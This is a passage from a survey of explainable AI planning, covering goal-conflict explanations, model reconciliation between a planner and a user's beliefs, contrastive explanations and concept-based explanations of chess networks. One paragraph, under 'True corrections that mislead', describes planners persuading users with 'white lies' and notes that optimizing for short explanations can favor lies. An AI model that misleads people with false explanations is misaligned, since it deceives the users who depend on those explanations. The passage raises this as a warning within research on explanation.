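Users often ask for too much, and then the best thing to change is the list of goals. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) finds counterfactuals for constraint problems by working out which requirements conflict and which the user could give up. Eifler, Hoffmann and colleagues developed a similar method for planning, which Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues build on in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026).

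The method uses two kinds of goal sets. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them would make the others achievable. A minimal correction is a set of goals that the user could drop to make all the rest achievable, where dropping only some of the set would not be enough.

In an example by Fouilhé and colleagues, a parent wants to go shopping (S), cook dinner (C) and take the children to a match (M). Cooking and the match both occupy the evening, so the only minimal conflict is {C, M}, and the minimal corrections are {C} and {M}. If there were also too little time to both shop and cook, {S, C} would be a second conflict, and the minimal corrections would be {C} and {S, M}. In general, a correction must include at least one goal from every conflict, so one can work out all the corrections from a complete list of conflicts.

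The simplest way to find the conflicts is to try sets of goals from smallest to largest. With S, C and M, the planner first tries each goal alone and finds a plan for all three. It then tries the pairs, and only {C, M} fails. The full set contains that pair, so it must also fail and needs no test. But 19 goals form more than half a million sets, and for each one that fails the planner has to prove that no plan exists. Eifler, Hoffmann and colleagues developed algorithms for this search. They also translate requirements about the course of a plan, such as "never bring the children shopping", into ordinary goals.

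With a list of conflicts, a program can answer "why not?" without planning again. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks why it leaves out cooking, the program looks for conflicts made up of cooking and goals the plan already achieves. It finds {C, M}, removes C, and answers that cooking conflicts with the match. This answer is more useful than one alternative plan because it covers every plan that includes cooking. But it leaves out the fact that both happen in the evening, so a parent who could move dinner to the afternoon would have to notice that herself.

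### Asking in conversation

The program by Fouilhé and colleagues lets people ask about conflicts in their own words. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, suggests questions, translates the user's question into one of six fixed types, and turns the formal answer into prose. A planner and a conflict-finding program work out the answer. For example, when a parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the system looks up the corrections that keep cooking in the plan and replies that she would have to cancel the match.

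Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people recruited online. Each had 15 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon with 19 possible goals. These goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each goal was worth points that only the participant could see, and higher scores earned larger bonuses. Half of the participants used the conversational system, while the others chose questions from a menu and received answers from templates.

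| | Conversation | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Questions asked, on average | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The two groups' scores were almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. But people who used the conversational system rated its explanations as more helpful. They asked half as many questions but used the conflict-finding program more heavily, because a single question such as "can I add any other goals?" set off many queries at once. In this group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, which was not true of the menu group. The scores don't support the interpretation by Fouilhé and colleagues that the conversational system led to better performance. The study had no group without explanations, because earlier work had found that explanations of goal conflicts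 were better than none.

Adding a language model creates a new source of errors. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system had translated 91 correctly. Most of the other nine led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to a reply produced without the conflict-finding program when it was needed. The researchers did not measure whether the final prose matched the formal answer, which matters because an exact list of conflicts is only useful if the user receives an accurate description of it. They also switched off the part that turns new wishes into formal goals, so that everyone worked on the same task.

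### How much to say

Miller argues that people want a contrast, not a full causal history, which suggests that answers should be short. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested this on belief-desire-intention agents, which choose among courses of action that a programmer has written in advance as a tree of goals and subgoals. They don't search as a planner does, but users can ask them the same kinds of questions.

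One of Winikoff's agents fetches coffee from a kitchen using its own staff card. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. The answer to "why your own card and not a colleague's?" keeps only two of them, that the agent's own card was available and that it prefers to use that one, because the program leaves out everything that applies equally to both options. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that once full explanations had more than about ten parts, contrastive ones stayed roughly the same length.

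He then showed 104 people six scenarios, three with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. The figures below are median trust on a five-point scale.

| | Full | Contrastive | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.17 | 3.67 | 3.5 |

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. In two of the six scenarios, the contrastive group was also more confident that the system had acted correctly, and in one they felt they understood it better. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can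 reduce trust. The systems had acted sensibly, so these doubts were misplaced. However, greater trust doesn't show that people understood the systems better, and the study measured understanding only by asking people how well they thought they understood.

When Winikoff asked people which kind of answer they preferred, they chose the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full answer in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full answer, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer explained why it had not tossed the pancake instead. That didn't help anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, because the program had left out that the pancake was ready. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil, as they can already do through the menus and forms in the planning systems.

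### Acting on the answer

Replanning also gives users a direct way to adjust what a planner does, which is the second half of Weld and Bansal's test. Suppose the nurse knows that cleaners are mopping the corridor from A to W. She forbids the robot to use it, the planner returns the route through B, and she can accept that plan rather than treat it only as an illustration. The domain model contains nothing about wet floors, but her constraint keeps the robot off this one. The constraint works even if the planner isn't optimal, because any valid plan for the restricted task must obey it.

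Editing a surrogate fitted to a neural network doesn't change the network. Someone who sees that LIME's surrogate for the husky classifier gives snow a large weight can set that weight to zero, but the network will go on using snow. To change the network, she would have to retrain it, perhaps on pictures of huskies without snow. The edit doesn't generally determine what the new network should be, because many different networks would match the edited surrogate near one picture and disagree elsewhere. The doctor could correct the pneumonia predictor by removing its asthma term because that term was part of the function that made the predictions.

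Users can only impose constraints that can be expressed in the domain model's vocabulary. In the system by Krarup and colleagues, the user and the planner must use the same names for all objects, actions and facts. The nurse can forbid a corridor, but she can't tell the robot to keep clear of trolleys if the domain model doesn't include trolleys. Forbidding an action in certain states can sometimes replace a missing precondition. For more complicated requests, Krarup and colleagues suggest approximating them by adding simple constraints one at a time.

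Their constraints also apply only to the current task. If the cleaners mop again tomorrow, the nurse will have to forbid the corridor again unless someone changes the domain model.

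## Correcting the user's picture of the task

The nurse learns from replanning that the route through B would cost 7. If she believes that driving from B to W costs only 1, she will expect that route to cost 4, and the 7 will puzzle her as much as the original plan did. The correct cost of the corridor from B to W would help her more than a second plan.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a plan puzzles people when their beliefs about the task differ from the planner's domain model. An explanation should therefore be a set of corrections to those beliefs, a method they call model reconciliation. They compare most earlier methods to a soliloquy because those methods explained a plan only in terms of the planner's own domain model.

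### The smallest sufficient correction

Suppose the nurse believes that A–W costs 4 and B–W costs 1, and is right about the other two corridors. There are four ways to correct her.

| What she is told | Route through A | Route through B | Route she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | B |
| A–W costs 3 | 5 | 4 | B |
| B–W costs 4 | 6 | 7 | A |
| Both | 5 | 7 | A |

Telling her the cost of B–W is enough. The simplest explanation that Chakraborti and colleagues consider corrects only beliefs about actions in the plan. Here it would cover A–W, the corridor the robot uses, but not B–W, so she would still expect B.

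To define this formally, let P be the planner's domain model, U the user's version of it, and π a plan that is optimal in P. C(π, M) is the cost of π in version M, or infinity if π doesn't work there, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. Each version is a set of separate statements, such as "B–W costs 4". An explanation E is a set of changes to U, each of which brings a statement into line with P. It is complete if

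C(π, U + E) = C\*(U + E)

which means that the plan is optimal in the corrected version. A minimal explanation is a complete one with the fewest changes.

To find the smallest set of corrections, a program starts from the user's version of the task and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. For each set, it runs a planner on the corrected version and checks whether any plan beats the robot's plan, π. It saves time by first trying corrections that involve actions in π or in the plan the user expects.

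### Explanations that later facts can overturn

The nurse's minimal explanation will survive anything else she learns about the map, because her only other mistake makes the route through A look worse than it is. Not every minimal explanation is so safe. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which can topple over if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. The user doesn't know three things:

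- driving requires a tucked arm
- driving requires a lowered torso
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

To this user, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Telling her that driving requires a tucked arm is a minimal explanation. But if she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the plan can't work, because as far as she knows nothing in it lowers the torso. A true fact can overturn a true explanation in this way only if the user has at least three mistakes: one that the explanation corrects, one that she corrects later, and one that remains.

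A lasting explanation, which Chakraborti and colleagues call monotonic, stays complete whichever of the remaining corrections the user learns. To find the smallest one, the program starts from the planner's domain model and puts the user's mistakes back, looking for the largest set that it can safely leave uncorrected. Fetch's plan fails in any model where tucking doesn't lower the torso, so every lasting explanation must include that effect, and the program can skip all larger sets that contain that mistake. The explanation can leave out either of the two requirements for driving, but not both, because tucking would then look pointless again. The smallest lasting explanation therefore consists of the effect of tucking and one of the requirements.

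Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four problems in each of three standard planning domains. They created the user's version by deleting random parts of the action descriptions.

| Domain | Differences | Minimal: size | Minimal: seconds | Lasting: size | Lasting: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 12–127 | 3–5 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 |
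| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 4–5 | 9–14 |

In the first two domains, a user could accept the plan after hearing at most half of the differences. In Logistics she had to hear nearly all of them, so the search saved little. Search time also grows quickly with the number of differences. For one BlocksWorld problem, finding a minimal explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

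### How hard the search is

A complete explanation always exists, because the planner can list every difference between its model and the user's picture of the task. Finding a short one is hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) proves that deciding whether there is an explanation of a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice meets a condition in every possible case. Here the choice is a set of corrections to the user's picture, and the condition is that no shorter plan works in the corrected version.

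Explaining a plan with the fewest corrections to the user's picture of the task is probably harder than finding the plan was. Planning in general is thought to be harder than producing such an explanation, but here the given plan limits how long any competing plan can be, and finding a plan within such a limit is only NP-complete.

Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, report that most methods still try sets of corrections blindly. They turn the problem into a game in which one player chooses the corrections and the other tries to show that the plan fails or that a shorter one exists. If the second player can't do either, the corrections are an explanation. On 100 test problems with a 30-minute limit, an existing solver for such games and blind search both found an explanation every time, but blind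 search was several times faster on the largest problems. The user's version of each problem had only five random changes to the starting facts, so blind search never had more than 32 sets to consider.

All these methods rely on checking that the plan is optimal. That isn't always possible for the hybrid systems Sarwar studies, and he questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

### Tests with people

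*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) first looked at whether people explain plans this way themselves. Participants played a robot inside a collapsed building and justified 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Twelve people were asked only to show that the route worked and was the best one, and most of them marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were also asked to use as little information as possible, and most of them gave minimal explanations. Both groups agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of an alternative, much as a replanning system would.

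In a second study, 27 people played the teammate outside the building. They saw the robot's route and a map that might be wrong, and had to judge whether the route was the best possible. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice".

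Most of the routes that came with explanations were optimal, though, so a participant who just trusted the robot would also have scored well. The best evidence that people used the corrections comes from a few maps where some participants received corrections showing that the route was passable but not that it was the best. These participants usually noticed the difference. The study didn't compare corrections with any other kind of explanation. It also supplied the map that gave participants their mistaken beliefs, so the program had an exact record of what to correct.

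### Choosing the plan the user expects

The robot could avoid the need for an explanation by going through B, as the nurse expects. Researchers call a plan explicable if it works in the planner's domain model and is optimal, or close to it, in the user's version. An explicable plan may have a high cost, however. In the rescue study, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average, while the plans that participants expected cost 16.

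Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, describe a planner, MEGA, that weighs the extra cost of a plan against the length of the explanation it would need. It considers plans that work in P and are optimal in the corrected version of U, and chooses the plan π and explanation E that minimise

|E| + α·(C(π, P) − C\*(P))

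where |E| is the number of corrections and α sets how much the extra cost matters. For the hospital robot, the route through B needs no correction but costs 2 more than the best route, so it scores 2α. The route through A needs one correction and scores 1. MEGA therefore chooses A if α is above ½ and B if it is below.

Sometimes none of the plans the user expects is possible. In one rescue example, rubble blocks the route the commander has in mind. The robot can clear a different passage and report one change to the map, or take a lower-cost route through a newly opened gap and report three. On the study's maps, compromises like the first option had an average plan cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while the optimal plans needed an average of 2.5 corrections.

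The human evidence on compromise plans is limited. It comes from the same 27 people, who asked for explanations about as often for compromise plans as for optimal ones, and less often for plans they expected. On the two maps that allowed a direct comparison, only 12 responses concerned compromise plans and 13 expected ones. People also asked about expected plans almost a third of the time, and failed to ask about 20 to 25% of the plans that should have looked wrong to them. Both results are a problem for the theory, which assumes users can work out the best plan from whatever facts they believe.

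The formula also scores one plan at a time. If the robot makes ten deliveries, going through B adds 20 in total, while the nurse only has to hear about the corridor once. A low α could keep the robot on the worse route for years and leave her belief uncorrected.

### Where the user's beliefs come from

The 2017 method assumes that the program has the user's version of the task in the same formal language as the planner's, but hospitals don't keep records of what their nurses believe about the corridors. This difficulty is much older than model reconciliation. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, recall that researchers on expert systems, rule-based programs that gave specialist advice, wanted programs to "try to figure out what the user knows or doesn't know".

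In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe one solution, giving a single explanation that works for several possible users. One nurse may believe that B–W costs 1, and another that A–W costs 6. Both will expect the route through B, and "A–W costs 3 and B–W costs 4" will persuade either of them. This explanation is longer than one written for a single nurse, and each nurse already knew half of it.

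The user's question is also evidence of what they believe. A nurse who asks "why not through B?" probably thinks B is at least as good as A, and some methods in the survey estimate her beliefs from that foil. But the foil alone can't show whether she underestimates B–W or overestimates A–W.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that doesn't need an explicit model of the user's beliefs. The method trains a program to predict whether a user who has heard certain facts will find a given step understandable, then searches for facts that make the plan's steps understandable. This requires data on how people react, and different people may react differently to the same facts.

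On a map with four corridors, it would be simpler to list all the costs. Guessing at the user's beliefs is worthwhile only when the domain model is too large to list in full.

Language models have made it easier to guess the user's picture of the task. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that uses one to help people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks "why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the language model identifies the action and the object and compares them with the robot's records in four steps.

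1. If the robot has no entry for that kind of object, the user has overestimated what it can recognise.
2. If the action is already possible, there is nothing to correct, and the robot tells the user so.
3. If the robot knows the object but hasn't located one nearby, it reports that.
4. If a precondition is missing, the robot names it. Otherwise it explains that nobody has trained it to do this.

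The program doesn't need a full account of the user's beliefs, because it can infer the relevant one from the user's question. Besch and colleagues tested it on 40 situations, three times each. It was right about missing objects every time and about missing preconditions 79% of the time. Many of its mistakes came from the robot's labels, such as "ikea_bagganas" for the kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the figure to 92%. A vision-language model given the same scenes but not the robot's records did considerably worse.

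These tests had no outside users, so it is unknown whether the explanations help the people they are meant for. The program also explains only why a single action is unavailable. It doesn't yet explain why one plan is better than another, which was the original purpose of model reconciliation.

### When the planner is the one that is wrong

Suppose cleaners are mopping A–W at noon and the nurse correctly believes that it now costs 9. She expects the route through B, which costs 7, because the route through A would cost 11. The planner still uses a cost of 3 for A–W, and the definition allows only changes that agree with the planner, so the explanation would replace her true belief with a false one. She would see the incorrect cost and could object, but the 2017 method has no step for using her objection.

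Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either the person or the robot is right. In their design, a conversation starts when the person interrupts the robot or does something it didn't predict. A language model then identifies which facts the person or the robot is missing. If the robot is missing facts, a language model updates the robot's domain model. If the person is missing facts, the robot states them and asks the person to repeat them. The process ends when each can predict the other's actions closely enough.

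Besch and colleagues have built a simpler version. If their robot explains that it can't put something in the microwave because the door is closed, the user can answer "But the microwave is open!", and the program changes the robot's record. When the robot has missed an object, the program may first suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. If that fails, the program adds the object on the user's word.

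Trusting the user makes sense when she can see the microwave and the robot's camera can't, but it would be riskier for facts she can't see, such as whether a pipe is under pressure. Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment, set at a dinner party, that would avoid contradictions between the user and the robot because both start with facts that are correct but incomplete. They report no results yet. Deciding whom to believe when the user and the robot do contradict each other is still an open problem.

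### True corrections that mislead

After hearing that B–W costs 4, the nurse agrees with the robot's route through A, but she still believes that A–W costs 4 and that the delivery costs 6. If the hospital resurfaces B–W and its cost falls to 2.5, she will compare 5.5 through B with 6 through A and expect the robot to switch. The robot will stay with A, because that route really costs 5. The minimal explanation justified the first plan but didn't let her predict the next, so she would fail Weld and Bansal's test of interpretability. A lasting explanation wouldn't help, since it ensures only that she keeps agreeing with this plan on the present map. Telling her the true costs of both A–W and B–W would let her predict that the robot will stay with A.

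Minimal explanations aren't unique either. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues cite a study in which users valued some corrections more than others that were equally good in theory. Counting corrections treats them all as equally useful and easy to understand.

A more serious risk is that the corrections could be false. The 2017 paper noted that a planner could persuade people with "white lies" if its corrections didn't have to agree with its own domain model, and later work covered in the survey shows how to generate them. Falsely telling the nurse that B–W is closed would work as well as telling her that it costs 4. Allowing lies can never make the shortest persuasive explanation longer, because every true explanation is still available. Optimizing only for short or satisfying explanations can therefore favor lies. The survey gives the same warning about learned predictions of what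 users will find understandable.

### What to correct when the model is learned

A neural network has no explicit corridor costs, so there would be none to correct in the user's picture. An explanation can still correct people's beliefs about how the network behaves, as LIME did when it helped people notice that the husky classifier relied on snow. But that correction came from a surrogate, which may itself be wrong, and there was no way to test whether it was complete. With a planner, a program can check that the plan is optimal given the user's corrected facts, but a network has no list of facts, other than its weights, from which its output follows.

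Work on summarising agents' behaviour may be the closest counterpart. The survey describes research by Isaac Lage and colleagues, who show people parts of an agent's behaviour and leave them to fill in the rest. They choose the parts using computational models of how people generalise from examples. Like model reconciliation, this method takes the user's mind into account, and it can work whether the agent searches or was trained. If it succeeds, people can predict what the agent will do, though they may still not know why.

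Some learned models contain explicit facts that a person could get wrong, such as the asthma term in Caruana's pneumonia predictor. A doctor surprised by that term can revise her belief about the function or decide that the function needs correcting.

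## Describing a search in words people use

Correcting the nurse's beliefs works because she and the planner both describe the hospital in terms of its corridors. A larger search may involve too many corridors to go through one by one, and some planners search over states that have no names.

Suppose the hospital expands, and junction B becomes an east wing with 200 junctions. The branch of the search that starts by entering the east wing now contains thousands of routes. The nurse wouldn't read a list of them, but she could use a sentence such as "every route through the east wing takes longer". Weld and Bansal posed this problem when they asked, "how does one succinctly and abstractly summarize a complete search subtree?"

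Explanations of image classifiers have a similar problem. LIME's image patches mean more to a user than single pixels, but Weld and Bansal point out that LIME chooses them without regard to how the classifier decides. Some important features, such as textures, may have no satisfying description, so an explanation may have to define new terms.

### Concepts as directions in a network

One common method for neural networks starts from examples. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. To find the concept "striped", researchers collect some pictures with stripes and some without, record the activations for each, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier has one weight per activation, and the list of weights, v, is the concept vector. For a new picture with activations z, the score

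v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

is high if the picture is striped. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two striped pictures and (1, 3) and (0, 2) for two plain ones. The vector (1, −1) gives the striped pictures a score of 2 and the plain ones a score of −2. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues used such vectors to test how sensitive a classifier is to concepts that users choose. Weld and Bansal suggest them as a way for users to add a term to an explanation.

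In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues applied the method to DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to guide MCTS. They could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself.

Other work suggests that networks represent human concepts less clearly in their deeper layers, which are closest to the decision. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, analysed a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. Detecting a concept also doesn't show that the network uses it. A network could encode the fact that White has both bishops without this affecting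 its choice of move.

### Finding a missing precondition

Many planners search with a simulator instead of a written domain model. The simulator returns the next state for any action, but it contains no list of preconditions to show the user, and a state may be just a string of numbers. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) build a vocabulary for explanations from the user's own concepts. The user names the properties she thinks matter, and a classifier learns to detect each one from examples of states with and without it. She then proposes a foil, which is an alternative plan, and the program runs it in the simulator to see whether it fails or just costs more than the planner's plan.

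Suppose the hospital uses a simulator that tracks the robot's wheels and the grip of the floor. While the cleaners are mopping, the robot goes through B, and the nurse asks why it doesn't go through A. In the simulator, the drive from A to W fails. Three of the nurse's concepts don't hold in the state where it fails: "the floor is dry", "the lights are on" and "the corridor is empty". Any of them could be the missing precondition, so the program tries the same drive in other states, which it reaches by random walks from the plan and the foil.

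| Sampled state | Floor dry | Lights on | Corridor empty | Drive | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Succeeds | "Lights on" is not needed |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Fails | Nothing |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Succeeds | "Corridor empty" is not needed |

Only "the floor is dry" remains, so the program's answer is that the robot can't drive from A to W because the floor isn't dry. If the program had eliminated all three concepts, that would have shown that the nurse's vocabulary was incomplete, and the program could have prompted her for more concepts. LIME gives no such warning, because it can fit weights to any features a developer supplies.

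A concept can also survive by luck, especially if it is present in nearly every state. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate a probability for each candidate. Let q be the share of all states in which a concept holds. They assume that a concept which isn't a precondition holds in the same share of the states where the action succeeds, whereas a true precondition holds in all of them. If the program starts from even odds and sees n independent successes, all with the concept present, the probability that the concept is a precondition is

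1 / (1 + qⁿ)

The full calculation also allows for classifier errors. Ten successes on dry floors raise the probability to only 74% if floors are dry in 90% of states, but to above 99.99% if they are dry in 20% of states.

This measure can be too cautious. In tests on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the program identified the right precondition for all four failed foils, but three of the answers had a probability of only about 50% because the concepts were so common. A user who asked to see only answers above 90% would have seen none of the four. The measure can also be too confident, because the experiments treated concepts as independent although many of the concepts people supplied overlapped. If the floor is dry exactly when no cleaner is present, both concepts will remain possible preconditions however many samples the program takes.

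When a foil is possible but costs more, the program looks for concepts that account for the cost. It uses what Sreedharan and colleagues call an abstract cost function:

C(c, a) = the lowest cost of action a in any state where the concepts c hold

In their example from Montezuma's Revenge, the plan costs 20, and the user asks why the character doesn't attack a skull in its way. The program's explanation is that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500. For a longer foil, the program adds up these minimum costs, using as few concepts as possible, until the total exceeds the plan's cost. The minimum of 500 is an estimate, because the program sampled only some states and may have missed one where attacking costs less.

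### What users made of these explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues also ran the program on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Thirteen students played the game and listed concepts they thought were relevant, and the program found the right precondition or cost in every case. This test is fairer than the one on Montezuma's Revenge, for which the researchers wrote the concepts themselves and made sure those concepts covered the failures.

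The researchers then asked people to choose between these explanations and plainer ones. For failed actions, 19 of 20 people preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts to a list of what each action cost, according to the paper's main table, but the appendix gives the number as 14. A preference of 14 out of 20 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

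In another test, 48 people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever they broke this rule, they saw an explanation and had to start again.

| | Concept explanation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish (seconds) | 44 | 134 |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because it measures what people could do after seeing the explanation. But the comparison strongly favoured concepts, because the concept explanation gave players the rule they were missing, while the map only highlighted an area that included the switch. The study shows that a short, true statement about the task helps people perform it, but it doesn't show that they understood how an agent had planned.

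### Simplifying the domain model

A planner with a written domain model can calculate minimum costs instead of estimating them from samples, which makes it possible to summarise a whole branch of a search exactly. The method is abstraction, which means explaining the plan with a simplified version of the domain model that merges places or drops facts.

In the expanded hospital, the abstract map could show the east wing as one place. Suppose entering the wing from D costs at least 3 and leaving it for the ward costs at least 4. Then every route through the wing costs at least 7, whatever path it takes inside, while the route through A costs 5. The statement "Any route through the east wing costs at least 7" therefore answers the nurse's question for thousands of routes at once, and she can check it by adding 3 and 4.

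The simplification can remove too much detail. Suppose the wing also has a quick exit at its far end that costs only 1. The minimum is now 3 + 1 = 4, which is less than 5, so the program can't rule the wing out. It can then add some detail back, for example by splitting the wing into a near half and a far half. If crossing between them costs at least 4, a route to the quick exit costs at least 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and a route that leaves from the near half still costs at least 7. Both are more than 5, so the program can rule the wing out again. The nurse now also needs to know that the quick exit is far from the entrance, but she still doesn't need the 200 junctions.

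This kind of abstraction can prove that a foil is worse, but not that a plan works. On the real map, a locked door inside the wing might block an abstract route with a cost of 4.

Sarwar mentions abstraction as a way to make explanations of complex systems more helpful. Fouilhé and colleagues treat choosing an abstraction level and using a fixed vocabulary as ways to summarise, since both leave out details that users don't need or don't know. The right level depends on the user. "The east wing" may suit the nurse, while an engineer who maintains the doors would want particular exits named.

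Adding more concepts can make an explanation more accurate but harder to compute. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) measured this trade-off for image classifiers. Vocabularies of 250 or more concepts did best on its test, but listing every explanation could take too long with that many concepts. A vocabulary of 150 was a good compromise.

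### Concepts for which people have no words

The nurse's concepts can describe only the parts of a search that she already has words for, but a strong planner may rely on patterns that nobody has named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such patterns in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

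They had no labelled examples of unknown concepts, so they used the search tree to create a contrast. From a given position, MCTS produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines with lower values or fewer visits. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues look for the vector v that minimises

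‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it makes most of the weights zero, which keeps the concept simple. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a program also has to require some margin between the two scores.) The vector then stands for something that the preferred line has more of than the worse one. The researchers reverse the inequality to find things that AlphaZero is trying to avoid. They also add worse lines that branch off later, because many different vectors could separate just one pair of lines.

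Most of the resulting vectors describe familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues filter them in two ways.

- To test whether a concept is teachable, they take an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero's network that rarely chooses the same move as the final version in positions showing the concept. They train it on some of those positions and test it on others. A concept is useful if this training helps more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
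- To test whether a concept is new, they try to rebuild its vector from the patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They keep it only if AlphaZero's games always allow a closer match.

The first stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

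| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample was tiny and some puzzles may have been harder than others. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this, but only the network experiment included such a comparison.

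One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but White would be losing if Black's pawn had not moved.

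People can follow this plan, but the concept behind it is harder to describe. The method produces a vector and a set of example positions, not a written description. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and that it isn't obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. They try to clarify each concept by measuring how it relates to named ones, such as control of space. The examples may be enough for a player with years of training, but a nurse who asked about a delivery route and received four sample deliveries would probably still be puzzled.

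### Motifs that hold on new positions

Language models can supply the missing words, but a fluent explanation may not identify what makes a move good. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, measure this with Stockfish 18, the strongest chess engine at the time. They explain a move by what becomes true after it but not after an alternative. Their method uses boards several moves later, unlike piece scores and SARFA's maps, which describe only the current board.

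The study used 100 positions from master games in which one move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and another loses that advantage. Stockfish generated likely continuations after each move. A language model was given four boards from each move's continuations and had to find a motif, a yes-or-no property written as a short program, that held after the better move but not after the worse one.

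It is easy to find a motif that separates eight boards. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" held on every board after the better move and on none after the worse one, but it doesn't explain White's advantage. Press and Golubev call such motifs brittle. They detect brittle motifs with nearby negatives, boards from continuations that start with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. Black still has a pawn on d6 on those boards, so the motif wrongly indicates that White is doing well.

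A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across three groups of eight new boards: those after the better move, those after the worse move, and the nearby negatives. A motif that is always true gets the first group right and the other two wrong, so it scores zero.

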